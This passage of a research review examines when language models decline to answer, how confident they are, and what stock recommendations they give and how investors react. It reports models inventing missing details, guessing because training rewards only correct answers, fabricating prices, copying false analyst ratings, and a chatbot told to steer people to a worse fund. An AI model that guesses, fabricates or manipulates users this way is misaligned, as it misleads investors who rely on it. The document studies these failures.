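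Two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than similar models without that training. They often invented details missing from the question. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining.

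Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also examined successive versions of a model called Tülu 3. Its last stage of training, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, made the model abstain less often. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models learn to guess when only correct answers are rewarded.

Two pairs of older models are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, and RealFin found the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, chose "none of the above" on 70% of questions, compared with 47% for DeepSeek-V3. RealFin's question format may explain why its result differs. A model can choose "none of the above" by eliminating the other options, whereas in an open conversation it has to decide for itself to withhold an answer.

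### Scores of late-2026 models

Newer models do much better on a test that deducts points for mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with difficult factual questions in six fields, including business, law and health. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when it has a more than 50% chance of being right.

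When the company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis later recorded 44 for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test. On the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and gets 79% of questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline, or only partly answer, the remaining 9%. About 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, a far lower selective risk than the 2025 models had on SimpleQA.

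But Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the 21% of questions it does not get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, much as Shah and colleagues did in their yearly revenue charts. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the older version of the test, so a company's models can change from guessing to declining within about a year.

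Argon's low hallucination rate does not make it better for every purpose. Its net score is at most 64, because Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different settings. Given its 4% hallucination rate, Argon therefore gets at most about 65% of questions right and declines or partly answers at least a third. Someone with no other source may prefer Fable 5.2, though Argon may suit people who can easily look up a missing fact. A heavier penalty for mistakes would also favour Argon. If each wrong answer lost three points, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43.

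A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate on the older version was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

### What search does to abstention

Web search gives a model more facts, but it can also make the model less likely to say that an answer is unavailable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half had answers, and the other half were about unknown facts, contained a false assumption or omitted a necessary detail. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state.

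With search, correct answers to answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstentions on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average rate for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

Xie and colleagues found that models abstained much more often when the pages retrieved by a search stated that the answer was unknown or the question was flawed. When someone asks about a very small company's cash reserves, a search may rarely find a page explaining that nobody has published the current figure. It is more likely to return old filings and press releases, which a model could mistake for an answer.

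### Confidence as a filter and as a guide to bet size

FinAbstain and similar designs use a confidence or uncertainty score to decide when to decline. Singh and Rezaeimanesh distinguish two uses of such a score in investing. A filter that keeps the most confident tenth of calls uses only the ranking of the scores. An investor who bets more on a call with a confidence of 0.9 than on one with 0.6 also uses the scores' values.

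To see why the difference matters, suppose a model is far too confident and researchers correct its scores using past results. The bet sizes below use one of Singh and Rezaeimanesh's formulas, which doubles the confidence and subtracts one, before any adjustment to the overall level of risk.

| Call | Original confidence | Corrected confidence | Original bet | Corrected bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
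| A | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

A filter that keeps one call in three picks A before and after the correction, because the correction leaves the order unchanged. The bets change from almost equal amounts on all three calls to six times as much on A as on C. The effect of a fixed cut-off also depends on the size of the scores. A cut-off of 0.6 would keep all three calls before the correction and none after it.

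Singh and Rezaeimanesh tested both uses on news about companies in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. They gave models the day's headlines about a company and had them predict whether its share price would rise or fall. They fitted every correction and cut-off on data from 2021 and tested them on data from 2022 and 2023.

The filtering test used two small open models and several measures of confidence, including the number a model stated and the probabilities it assigned to the words UP and DOWN. A fixed confidence cut-off did not reliably improve accuracy or returns in any of the 18 combinations. The predictions were right only 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, while always predicting the more common direction would have been right 53.8% of the time. Confidence scores barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. Correcting the scores cut one measure's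 average error from about 0.47 to 0.03 or 0.04, but did not help them make that distinction.

Corrected scores looked more promising for bet sizing, but the gain depended on how the overall size of the bets was set. When Singh and Rezaeimanesh set it once, using 2021 data, corrected scores raised the yearly return across nine models, after a deduction for risk, from 2.7% to 12.0% (a gain of 9.2 percentage points before rounding). When they instead adjusted it about once a month to keep risk near a target, the gain shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

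Much of the original gain also did not depend on confidence predicting success. When the researchers shuffled the records of which calls had been right and refitted the corrections, the real gain exceeded the average shuffled gain by only 3.6 points. The remaining 5.6 points probably came from how the method changed the bets.

An "I do not know" filters out a recommendation instead of making a position smaller. The gains from adjusting position sizes are therefore weak evidence that abstention helps, even before risk control reduces those gains.

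### Token-level confidence

A larger model gave better results with a different sample of news. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026), a paper issued by the asset manager Amundi, reports a test in which GPT-4o classified each of 100,000 news items as positive or negative for a company's share price. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The researchers measured its confidence by how far the probability of its chosen answer was from 0.5.

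GPT-4o matched the direction of that day's price movement about 64.5% of the time in the tenth of cases where its confidence was highest, and less than half the time in the groups where its confidence was lowest. Chen and colleagues then used overnight news to simulate a trading strategy like Lopez-Lira and Tang's. A confidence filter removed an average of 18% of the news items and raised the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with their volatility, from 4.24 to 5.15. Trades based on the removed items had a Sharpe ratio not statistically different from zero.

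This is evidence that abstaining when confidence is low can remove weak recommendations. But the strategy's high Sharpe ratios came mainly from bets against small, thinly traded companies that few analysts cover, and ordinary investors seldom make such bets. The filter also relied on probabilities that chatbots do not normally show users.

The model's stated confidence was much less useful, and filtering by it did not improve the strategy. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o stated higher confidence after calling news positive than after calling it negative, even when the token probabilities were similar. The model generated the number after its answer, so the answer could influence the number. If the same happens with stock recommendations, the 80% in a chatbot's "BUY, 80% confident" may come partly from the word BUY.

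Chen and colleagues found that a difference in token probability as small as 0.99 versus 0.999 could matter for returns. Token probabilities are therefore useful for ranking recommendations, but not as literal chances of being right.

### A model score with no effect on the forecast

A carefully produced score can still have no influence on a decision. In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, Mohanty (2026) asked a model to read each day's headlines and rate their importance for US shares from 0 to 100. A separate statistical formula was supposed to combine this rating with market data to forecast the next day's risk for two large funds that track share indexes.

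Mohanty restricted the rating's weight in the formula to zero or above. Fitting the formula to 2022 data produced a weight of zero in all four forecasts, so the 856 ratings that the model produced for later days had no effect on any of them. Allowing negative weights let the rating affect the forecasts but did not reliably improve them.

Mohanty's study concerns market-wide risk, not confidence or abstention, but it shows why displaying a model's score does not establish that the score affects the forecast. Mohanty recommends testing the score before relying on it, by deliberately changing it and checking whether the forecast changes. Developers could test a stock chatbot the same way, by lowering its confidence score and checking whether it stops recommending the stock.

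### When stated beliefs and choices differ

A chatbot can also estimate the odds well but make a choice that does not follow from them. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, gave eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, a repeated choice between a stock and a bond that always paid $3. The stock either gained or lost $10, with a 75% chance of a gain if it was "good" and a 25% chance if it was "bad".

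The models did not know which kind of stock they had, but could learn from its payoffs over six rounds. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its average payoff is

10*p* − 5

The stock's average payoff exceeds the bond's $3 only when the probability *p* is above 0.8. A model that estimates *p* at 0.6 should therefore choose the bond, because the stock would pay $1 on average.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model an image and asked what memories it brought to mind. The images ranged from happy scenes, such as a marriage proposal, to upsetting ones, such as a crying athlete. Zheng told the model that the images had nothing to do with the investment. After each payoff, the model stated the probability that the stock was good.

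Positive images made the models more likely to choose the stock but hardly changed their judgment of it. Zheng sorted the images into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The probabilities the models stated varied little with the images and stayed close to the correct values.

Even without the images, the models often chose the stock when their own stated probability favoured the bond. This mismatch also remained when Zheng told them to base the choice only on that probability. A human investor might make the same choice because they enjoy risk, but a steady taste for risk would not vary with irrelevant images.

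Stated beliefs still strongly influenced the models' choices. When a model's stated probability was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of choosing the stock in the next round was about 10 points higher. The images affected the GPT-5 models less. Newer models' choices may therefore follow their stated beliefs more closely, although Zheng did not test the models released in late 2026.

This result explains how a chatbot could express justified doubt and still recommend a share. The chatbot generates both the doubt and the recommendation as text, and it can say BUY even when the odds it states are not good enough. The rest of the conversation can influence one more than the other. For example, if a person describes a wonderful holiday and then asks about a share, the chatbot might give the same 60% chance of success as it would have otherwise, but be more likely to say BUY.

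Zheng's models had to choose one of the two investments and could not abstain, so the experiment does not show whether irrelevant details also change how often a model declines. Evidence on abstention is mixed. Confidence helped predict when Qwen 80B abstained, but the odds given to Moon's smaller models had little effect on whether they did. Asking a model for its confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it declines when that confidence is low.

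### From test scores to a single company

These tests can reveal habits that would make a stock chatbot unsafe, such as filling in missing premises or guessing when it lacks a fact, but not how likely its next answer about a particular company is to be wrong. AA-Omniscience includes business questions but has no published scores for individual companies, and Fable 5.2's 13% error rate covers all six fields. The rate for a company worth $40 million could be much higher.

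The tests on financial news also favour companies that get a lot of coverage. Singh and Rezaeimanesh included only 61 companies, each with at least 30 days of news in 2021. Chen and colleagues looked separately at the ten companies with the most news in their sample. GPT-4o was least confident about Disney when the news concerned mergers, and about Tesla when it concerned the space programme. A single confidence score could therefore hide large differences between topics, even for a famous company.

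Someone could test a chatbot on a small company by asking questions whose answers appear in the company's annual report, but a short test would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the chatbot declined 12 of 20 questions, answered six correctly and got two wrong. Its observed selective risk, the error rate on the questions it answered, would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 65%. Asking the same 20 questions about 200 companies of similar size would give a more precise estimate for the group, but the risk for any one company could still differ.

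## What models recommend when they do not decline

Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of stock recommendations from language models, and these favour large companies that the press often writes about. The audits tell us little about when a model would decline, because some allowed only buy or sell, one discarded refusals before analysing the rest, and another left out hold recommendations.

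### Requests for a list of stocks

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) have gathered recommendations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day since August 2025. They asked the models for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over the next year and, separately, to manage an existing portfolio. They recorded each answer before the returns were known, so the models could not have recalled how the shares performed.

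ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings and put 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia throughout the period. Many sectors were missing. Altiorem's summary of the research, *AI managed household portfolios*, adds that Gemini's portfolios had a median of 4.5 stocks, and that semiconductor companies made up an average of 40.9% of the AI portfolios. The recommended companies were about 15 times as large as the average company in the data and had an average of 156,800 news articles each, compared with 16,500 for the average company.

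Over six months, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points. Carlin and colleagues then compared each stock with others of similar size, recent performance and price relative to the company's book value. The advantage shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant, so someone who had bought similar stocks would have done about as well.

The portfolios were also risky. Those built without instructions about risk had an average beta of 1.6, meaning they tended to move 1.6% for each 1% move in the market. Holding so much of one company adds to the risk. Nvidia's shares fell 47.1% between 7 October and 20 November 2026, according to prices Zhang checked. A portfolio with a fifth of its money in Nvidia would have lost about 9% from that holding alone.

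### Companies that go unmentioned

A chatbot that knows nothing about a company can abstain without saying so, by leaving the company off its list of recommendations. Lopez-Lira and Tang's headlines covered 4,123 US companies, and a list of 20 stocks would omit more than 99% of them. The person who asked cannot tell whether the chatbot lacked information about a missing company, judged it a bad investment or never considered it.

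Silent abstention does prevent a BUY on an obscure company, but the user still receives a list of 20 other shares to buy, whereas "I do not know" might have led them to leave their savings where they were. Nothing in the list shows that the chatbot would be unreliable if asked about a company it left out. The omission also doesn't help someone who already owns shares in one of those companies and wants to know whether to sell.

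The request probably accounts for some of the concentration, since an investor who wants to beat an index has to hold something different from it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied broader financial advice from GPT-5.2 in *AI Financial Advice* and found that following that advice would lead people to invest more widely in diversified funds and keep larger savings buffers. A person who asks how to invest may therefore get safer advice than one who asks which stocks to buy.

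Chatbots could also challenge a request that nobody can answer reliably, but they often don't. For *What Five AIs Told Me About 2026's Best Investment*, Snowball (2026) ran an informal test in December 2025, asking five chatbots which type of asset would have the highest return in 2026. All five answered, and none objected that the question was unanswerable or asked about the investor's needs.

### Refusals removed before the analysis

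In a larger audit, *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did record refusals but discarded them. They asked seven models to recommend stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts, using prompts that varied the budget, investment length, risk tolerance, state of the economy and product type. For stocks, the models had to reply with only the stock code and, where the prompt gave a budget, the amount to invest. Because the instructions banned explanations, a model would have had to break them to hedge or report having little information about a company.

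Zhi and colleagues kept 475,438 of 551,250 replies. They describe the other 14% as invalid outputs without a recommendation, typically refusals, and detected them by words such as "cannot" and "sorry". They do not report what share of replies about stocks they discarded, or separate abstentions from policy refusals. They discarded only 6.6% of replies when they asked the models to divide money among types of asset without choosing particular products.

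Some prompts asked for small companies and others for large ones, so Zhi and colleagues could use the discarded replies to check whether models declined more often when asked for small ones. They also removed stock codes that did not exist. An ordinary user would discover such an error only when trying to place the order.

The remaining recommendations were highly concentrated. Zhi and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product receives the same amount of money and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to a few. The seven models averaged 0.95 for stocks. Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of its stock money into Apple. GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its answers, an estimate based on the average length of its lists. Changes to the prompt, such as asking the models to treat products fairly, lowered the index by only 0.02 on average.

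Even the score of 0.95 understates the concentration, because it counts only products that a model named at least once. A model that always split the money equally between the same three stocks would score 0, although it ignored every other company. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the fewest different stocks, 278. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the most, 2,961, but still directed most of the money to a small fraction of them.

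These models date from 2024 or earlier. Recommendations that Carlin and colleagues collected later suggest that newer models still tend to recommend famous companies, though Nvidia has replaced Apple and Microsoft as the most common choice.

### Firmer views about larger companies

A model cannot silently leave out a company that a user asks about by name, but it may already be biased for or against that company before it reads any evidence. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which company names or prior knowledge distorted models' financial judgments.

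*Your AI, Not Your View* tested what six models recommend when they cannot decline, using invented evidence about 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years. Each prompt contained equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling, each with a predicted price change of 5%. The models could answer only "buy" or "sell", although "no view" would have been the most sensible reply to such evenly balanced evidence.

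The researchers asked about each company ten times, with the arguments in random order, and calculated a preference score:

preference = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

A model that always gave the same answer would score 1, and one that flipped a fair coin would average about 0.25, since ten flips rarely split evenly.

| Model | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|
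| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The scores show that models' recommendations were more one-sided for the largest companies, whether towards buying or selling. The researchers conclude that most models prefer large companies, but the score does not establish this because it ignores direction. Nine buys and one sell give a score of 0.8, and so do one buy and nine sells. The differences by size were statistically significant for four models but not for Mistral-24B or GPT-4.1. Even the smallest companies tested belonged to the S&P 500, so the results do not directly show how models would treat a company worth $40 million.

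The models' preferences were also hard to change when the evidence was mixed. Models reversed their decisions almost every time when the researchers presented only evidence against their usual choice, but much less often when some supporting evidence was included, even though most of the evidence was still against that choice. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, were among the least likely to reverse their decisions.

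Stronger opposing arguments only partly overcame this resistance. In a test of investment styles, the researchers gave each model arguments for its preferred style that predicted a 5% move and opposing arguments that predicted a 15% move. Most models still reversed their decisions less than 60% of the time. The researchers note that their method may not suit models trained to reason at length, because those models can compare the percentages and calculate the better choice.

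The side a model takes in such a contest may also differ from what it recommends freely. The six models tended to favour the contrarian argument that a fallen share would recover over the argument that a rising share would keep rising, but the portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected leaned towards shares that had recently risen.

### Buy, sell and uncounted holds

In Zhang's record of daily calls, all three models recommended Buy far more often than Sell. The table also shows each model's share of stock-days (one stock on one day) with a Buy or Sell call, calculated from the published counts. A market counts as calm if the Nasdaq-100 had not fallen over roughly the previous trading month.

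| Model | Sells, as a share of calls | Stock-days with a call | Right in calm markets | Right after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.8% | 26% | 48.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemini | 8.5% | 16% | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek | 27.5% | 18% | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Always saying Buy | 0% | 100% | 53.2% | 61.9% |

The models made no Buy or Sell call on most stock-days. Most of those stock-days were presumably holds, but Zhang does not report how often the models held or whether a hold was advice.

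If the holds had screened out weak recommendations, the remaining calls should have been right more often than a simple rule of rating every stock a Buy every day. In calm markets, Claude's and Gemini's calls were right less often than that rule, and DeepSeek's were right slightly more often. After a fall, all three did about as well as the rule. The evidence that these models held back at the right moments is therefore weak.

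A model that rarely recommends selling can cost investors money when the market falls. Zhang simulated an investor who bought $500,000 of stock each time Claude recommended Buy and never sold. By late November 2026, after a sharp fall in technology shares, that investor would have lost 11.7% of the money spent, compared with 11.4% for one who followed DeepSeek's Buys. DeepSeek recommended Sell more readily, but this could help only an investor who acted on those recommendations.

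### Why a second model adds little protection

A cautious person might ask a second chatbot and buy only if both say Buy. This works well if the two make their mistakes independently. Let *p* be the chance that each model is right and ρ the correlation between their errors. If a stock can only rise or fall, two models that agree are either both right or both wrong, and the chance that they are right is

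(*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)) / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 2ρ*p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent (ρ = 0), they are right 69% of the time when they agree. In Zhang's data the average correlation was 0.96, and at that level they are right only 60.2% of the time when they agree.

Zhang found that taking a majority vote of the three models did not improve accuracy. On stock-days when all three made a call, their average accuracy was 60.1%, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time. Three equally accurate but independent models would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time. Zhang calculates the effective number of independent voters as 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the models. The result is 1.03, so someone who consults all three gets little more than one opinion.

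The high correlation doesn't prove that the models reason alike. Two models that always recommend Buy are right and wrong on the same days, so their errors correlate perfectly regardless of how they arrive at it. Almost all the three-way calls in calm markets were unanimous Buys, as were 95.6% of those after a fall. Zhang also proved that as a shared bias toward Buy grows, the accuracy of a unanimous Buy approaches the share of the time that stocks rise overall.

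A second model could still help if calls are more often right when both models make one. On 100 calm stock-days, all three models gave a Buy or Sell, and their calls were right 62% of the time. Claude's other calls in calm markets were right only about 45% of the time, according to the published counts. A Hold from a second chatbot might therefore be more useful as a warning than a Buy would be as reassurance. But many of those 100 calls overlap in time or concern the same stocks, so the difference could be chance.

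The results come from one author's ledger of large companies, which the author selected and added to during the study. All three models were trained on a great deal of text about those companies. For obscure companies, their errors might be less correlated if each model produced different false claims, or just as correlated if all three relied on the same few promotional pages.

### When the model must look up its facts

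Retrieval gives a model current information, but the model still has to find the right figures and use them correctly. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested this at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to rate all 35 companies in Spain's main share index. The models could search the web and had to score each company from 0 to 1 on its chance of beating the market.

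The models had to give every company a score, so they filled gaps in their information instead of declining. One model rated the travel technology firm Amadeus IT Group using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire AG. In other replies, a model cited a closing price that did not exist, combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, replaced missing earnings with zero, or gave every bank the same default score of 0.85.

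One reply lowered a company's score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty". Nothing in the method justified the adjustment, and the new score still looks as precise as any other.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk do not report how often these errors occurred, because the rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model. They say the errors became less common over the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026.

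The researchers simulated buying the five highest-rated companies each month and betting against the five lowest-rated. When the ratings came from a simple question, the strategy beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which was not statistically different from zero. Detailed instructions about which financial measures to use raised the average to 2.2%, and having a person correct the model's mistakes raised it to 3.0%. Ordinary investors are most likely to ask the simple question, and they are also the least able to correct the model's mistakes.

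### What official filings added

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also uploaded each company's official filings from the previous month and asked for a new score, which they averaged with the score from the original prompt. Gemini's free version could not read attachments when the study began, so this test covered only the other three services. The table shows the average of the results for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

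| Type of request | Monthly gain over the index, without filings | With filings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | −0.1% | 1.8% |
| Detailed instructions | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Detailed instructions and human corrections | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The filings helped most when the model had the least guidance. They raised the share of correct predictions from 56% to 59% with the simple question, but barely changed it with the other two types of request.

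These gains may not all come from what the filings contained. Averaging two scores can reduce random errors even if the second score adds no information, and the study did not test an average of two ordinary scores for comparison. Ten months is also a short period, and the three-point rise in accuracy is based on 700 predictions, so it could be due to chance.

DeepSeek did worse with the filings. It often failed to read long documents in full and produced oversimplified summaries that missed relevant information. Its handling of filings improved in the second half of the study but still trailed the other services. A person who sees a file attached to the conversation may therefore wrongly assume that the model has read it in full.

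### Copying opinions from documents

Documents contain opinions as well as facts, and models may copy the opinions. *Fin-Bias* tested this with 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies. Each report opened with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The researchers gave the models the original reports, the same reports without the opening sentence, and versions with a false rating in its place. The models had to choose one of the three ratings, so they could not abstain.

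GPT-5 agreed with the analyst on 87.4% of the reports that left out the analyst's rating and 94.6% of those that included it. When the rating was false, GPT-5 repeated it 33.5% of the time and GPT-4 did so 48.8% of the time, even though the rest of the report could contradict it. The results for all 19 models average 38%, more than the 30% given in the paper's text.

GPT-5 probably would not have chosen many of the false ratings by itself. When it saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst on only 12.6% of reports. A false rating always differed from the analyst's, so GPT-5's own judgment should have matched the false rating on at most 12.6% of reports. Much of its agreement with false ratings beyond that level is probably copying.

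Copying the analysts did not produce good forecasts either. The researchers graded each rating by how the share later performed, counting about 30% of cases as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. Analysts had rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 26 of the 8,868 bearish. The analysts were right 33% of the time, and so were most models that saw their ratings. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time.

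Removing sentences with strong opinions raised accuracy to only 35.9% for GPT-4 and 37.7% for Yi-1.5-9B, the best model. A model given about 4,000 tokens of detailed analysis on a company can therefore still lack a sound basis for a rating.

### Do documents cure ignorance of small companies?

A model that reads the right company's annual report in full can learn facts it never memorised, such as last year's sales and debts. Such documents are less likely to supply the information needed to recommend a stock. For a large company, a search also finds independent news and analysts' reports that can expose problems, but a tiny company may have neither.

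A model may also rely more on documents when it has little other information about the company. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, models had weaker prior views about the smaller companies. If that trend continues for companies smaller than those in the S&P 500, a model would have almost no prior view about a tiny company and would tend to adopt the view in the documents. *Fin-Bias* shows how easily models can adopt a false rating, even when a long report contains contrary evidence.

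Giving a model documents about a company could also remove its reason to decline. Some models decline when a name is unfamiliar, but a press release describing the company's products and plans gives the model plenty of material for a plausible answer. It may then recommend buying the stock with no more independent evidence than before. This has not been shown for small companies, since the Spanish study covered only the country's largest firms and neither it nor *Fin-Bias* allowed models to abstain.

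A model that can search documents may still decline to answer when a search fails. In the early FinanceBench test, GPT-4-Turbo left most questions unanswered even though it could search the filings.

Researchers could separate the two effects by asking about the same few hundred small companies under four conditions: with no documents, with the latest annual report, with a promotional press release, and with the annual report of a different company that has a similar name. In each condition, they would let the model abstain and would also test its knowledge of basic facts. If the annual report reduced abstentions and improved the model's knowledge, it would be supplying information the model lacked. If the press release or the wrong company's report reduced abstentions just as much, documents would be removing the cue to abstain without supplying the missing knowledge.

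## What investors do with AI answers and refusals

In experiments, people readily follow a chatbot's financial advice and struggle to tell good advice from bad. Researchers know much less about what investors do when a chatbot expresses doubt or declines to answer, because most experiments on hedges and refusals have covered topics other than investing.

### Telling good advice from bad

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people from their university who were interested in investing for *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, and obtained valid data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. A chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four companies with the chatbot, one at a time,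 and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. The chatbot's prompt included share prices, a business summary and a recent earnings call for each company, so it did not have to rely on memory for these facts.

A financial expert had scored the same companies against the investor's preferences. The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which for four companies without ties is

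ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. If the participant swaps two neighbouring companies and gets the rest right, the score is 0.8.

| What the chatbot knew about the investor | Average correlation with the expert |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Whatever the interview produced | 0.31 |
| Interviews that captured more than half the preferences | 0.48 |
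| Interviews that captured half or fewer | −0.23 |

Participants' scores for trust, usefulness and overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the first two versions. They rated the personalised version higher only for the financial knowledge it provided. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that inexperienced investors have nothing to protect them when the model makes a mistake.

The −0.23 may overstate the harm the chatbot did. Some interviews failed because participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and they may have made the same mistake when ranking companies, whatever the chatbot told them.

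A second group of participants compared an extroverted chatbot with a conscientious one. They were more willing to use the extroverted one (5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although their rankings after talking to it matched the expert's less closely (0.12 against 0.26). With about 30 rankings for each chatbot, the difference in quality could easily be chance, but better results do not explain the participants' preference.

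Takayanagi and colleagues did not test a chatbot that said "I do not know" when it lacked information, so their results show why a person might need that answer but not whether it would have improved the rankings.

### Advice that promotes the wrong choice

Ranking companies was a hard task, but chatbots can also mislead people about easy choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the study had 3,700 participants and that the share fell from 64% to 34%. Human advisers who were paid to persuade also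 swayed people, but significantly less.

The chatbot in this experiment followed an instruction to mislead, whereas a chatbot that gives bad stock advice is more likely to do so because it lacks information. In both cases, the user sees a fluent argument for a poor choice.

### Conversations that take no side

A chatbot can also do harm without recommending anything. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people rate their agreement with common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100. One of their three preregistered studies compared four groups and counted a belief as entrenched if it moved at least 5 points further in its original direction.

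| What participants did | Change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Beliefs entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons for the belief | No significant change | About 20% |
| Discussed it with a chatbot given no instruction to correct it | No significant change | 27.6% |
| Discussed it with a chatbot told to correct it | 49 points weaker | About 8% |

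The average belief barely moved in the third group, so reporting only averages would have hidden the entrenchment. Ross and colleagues think the chatbot sometimes made the misconception seem reasonable. They asked GPT-4o five times whether it agreed with each of ten misconceptions, and its answers to some ranged from agreement to disagreement.

If a chatbot declines to recommend a small company's stock but keeps discussing the company's industry, someone who already expects the share price to soar might leave the conversation more convinced. Ross and colleagues tested general misconceptions, though, and measured beliefs, not purchases.

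In another of the studies, corrections lasted at least ten days. In the third, arguments pitched below a person's financial sophistication were about 29 points weaker, so an experienced investor may dismiss a refusal that comes with an explanation written for beginners.

Correcting people works best when someone knows the right answer. A chatbot can safely be firm with a person who thinks a $4 share must be cheaper than a $400 one, because you can't tell what a company is worth from the price of one share. Nobody can be as sure whether a $40 million company's shares will rise, and a model told to persuade people either way could mislead them as effectively as the chatbot that promoted the worse fund.

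*The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots encourage people to invest in the stock market but also help them seek confirmation, since users can prompt even an unbiased model to validate what they want to believe. An investor who gets "I do not know enough about this company" could then ask for three reasons why its shares might double. The model would probably supply them, even though it has no more information about the company than before.

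### Words of doubt

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an early experiment on hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still relied on some wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

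If investors respond in the same way, "I'm not sure about this company" would protect them better than "markets are unpredictable". The general warning applies to every stock, so it gives investors no reason to doubt one BUY recommendation more than another.

A hedge that makes people ignore good and bad recommendations equally can cost them money. Suppose it stops 30 people from each following a BUY recommendation that, as before, gains $10 if right and loses $15 if wrong. If half the recommendations are right, the hedge prevents 15 losses and 15 gains, which saves the group $75. If 70% are right, it prevents nine losses and 21 gains, which leaves the group $75 worse off. A hedge that appears mainly on wrong answers helps at either level of accuracy, but the model must be able to detect which answers are doubtful.

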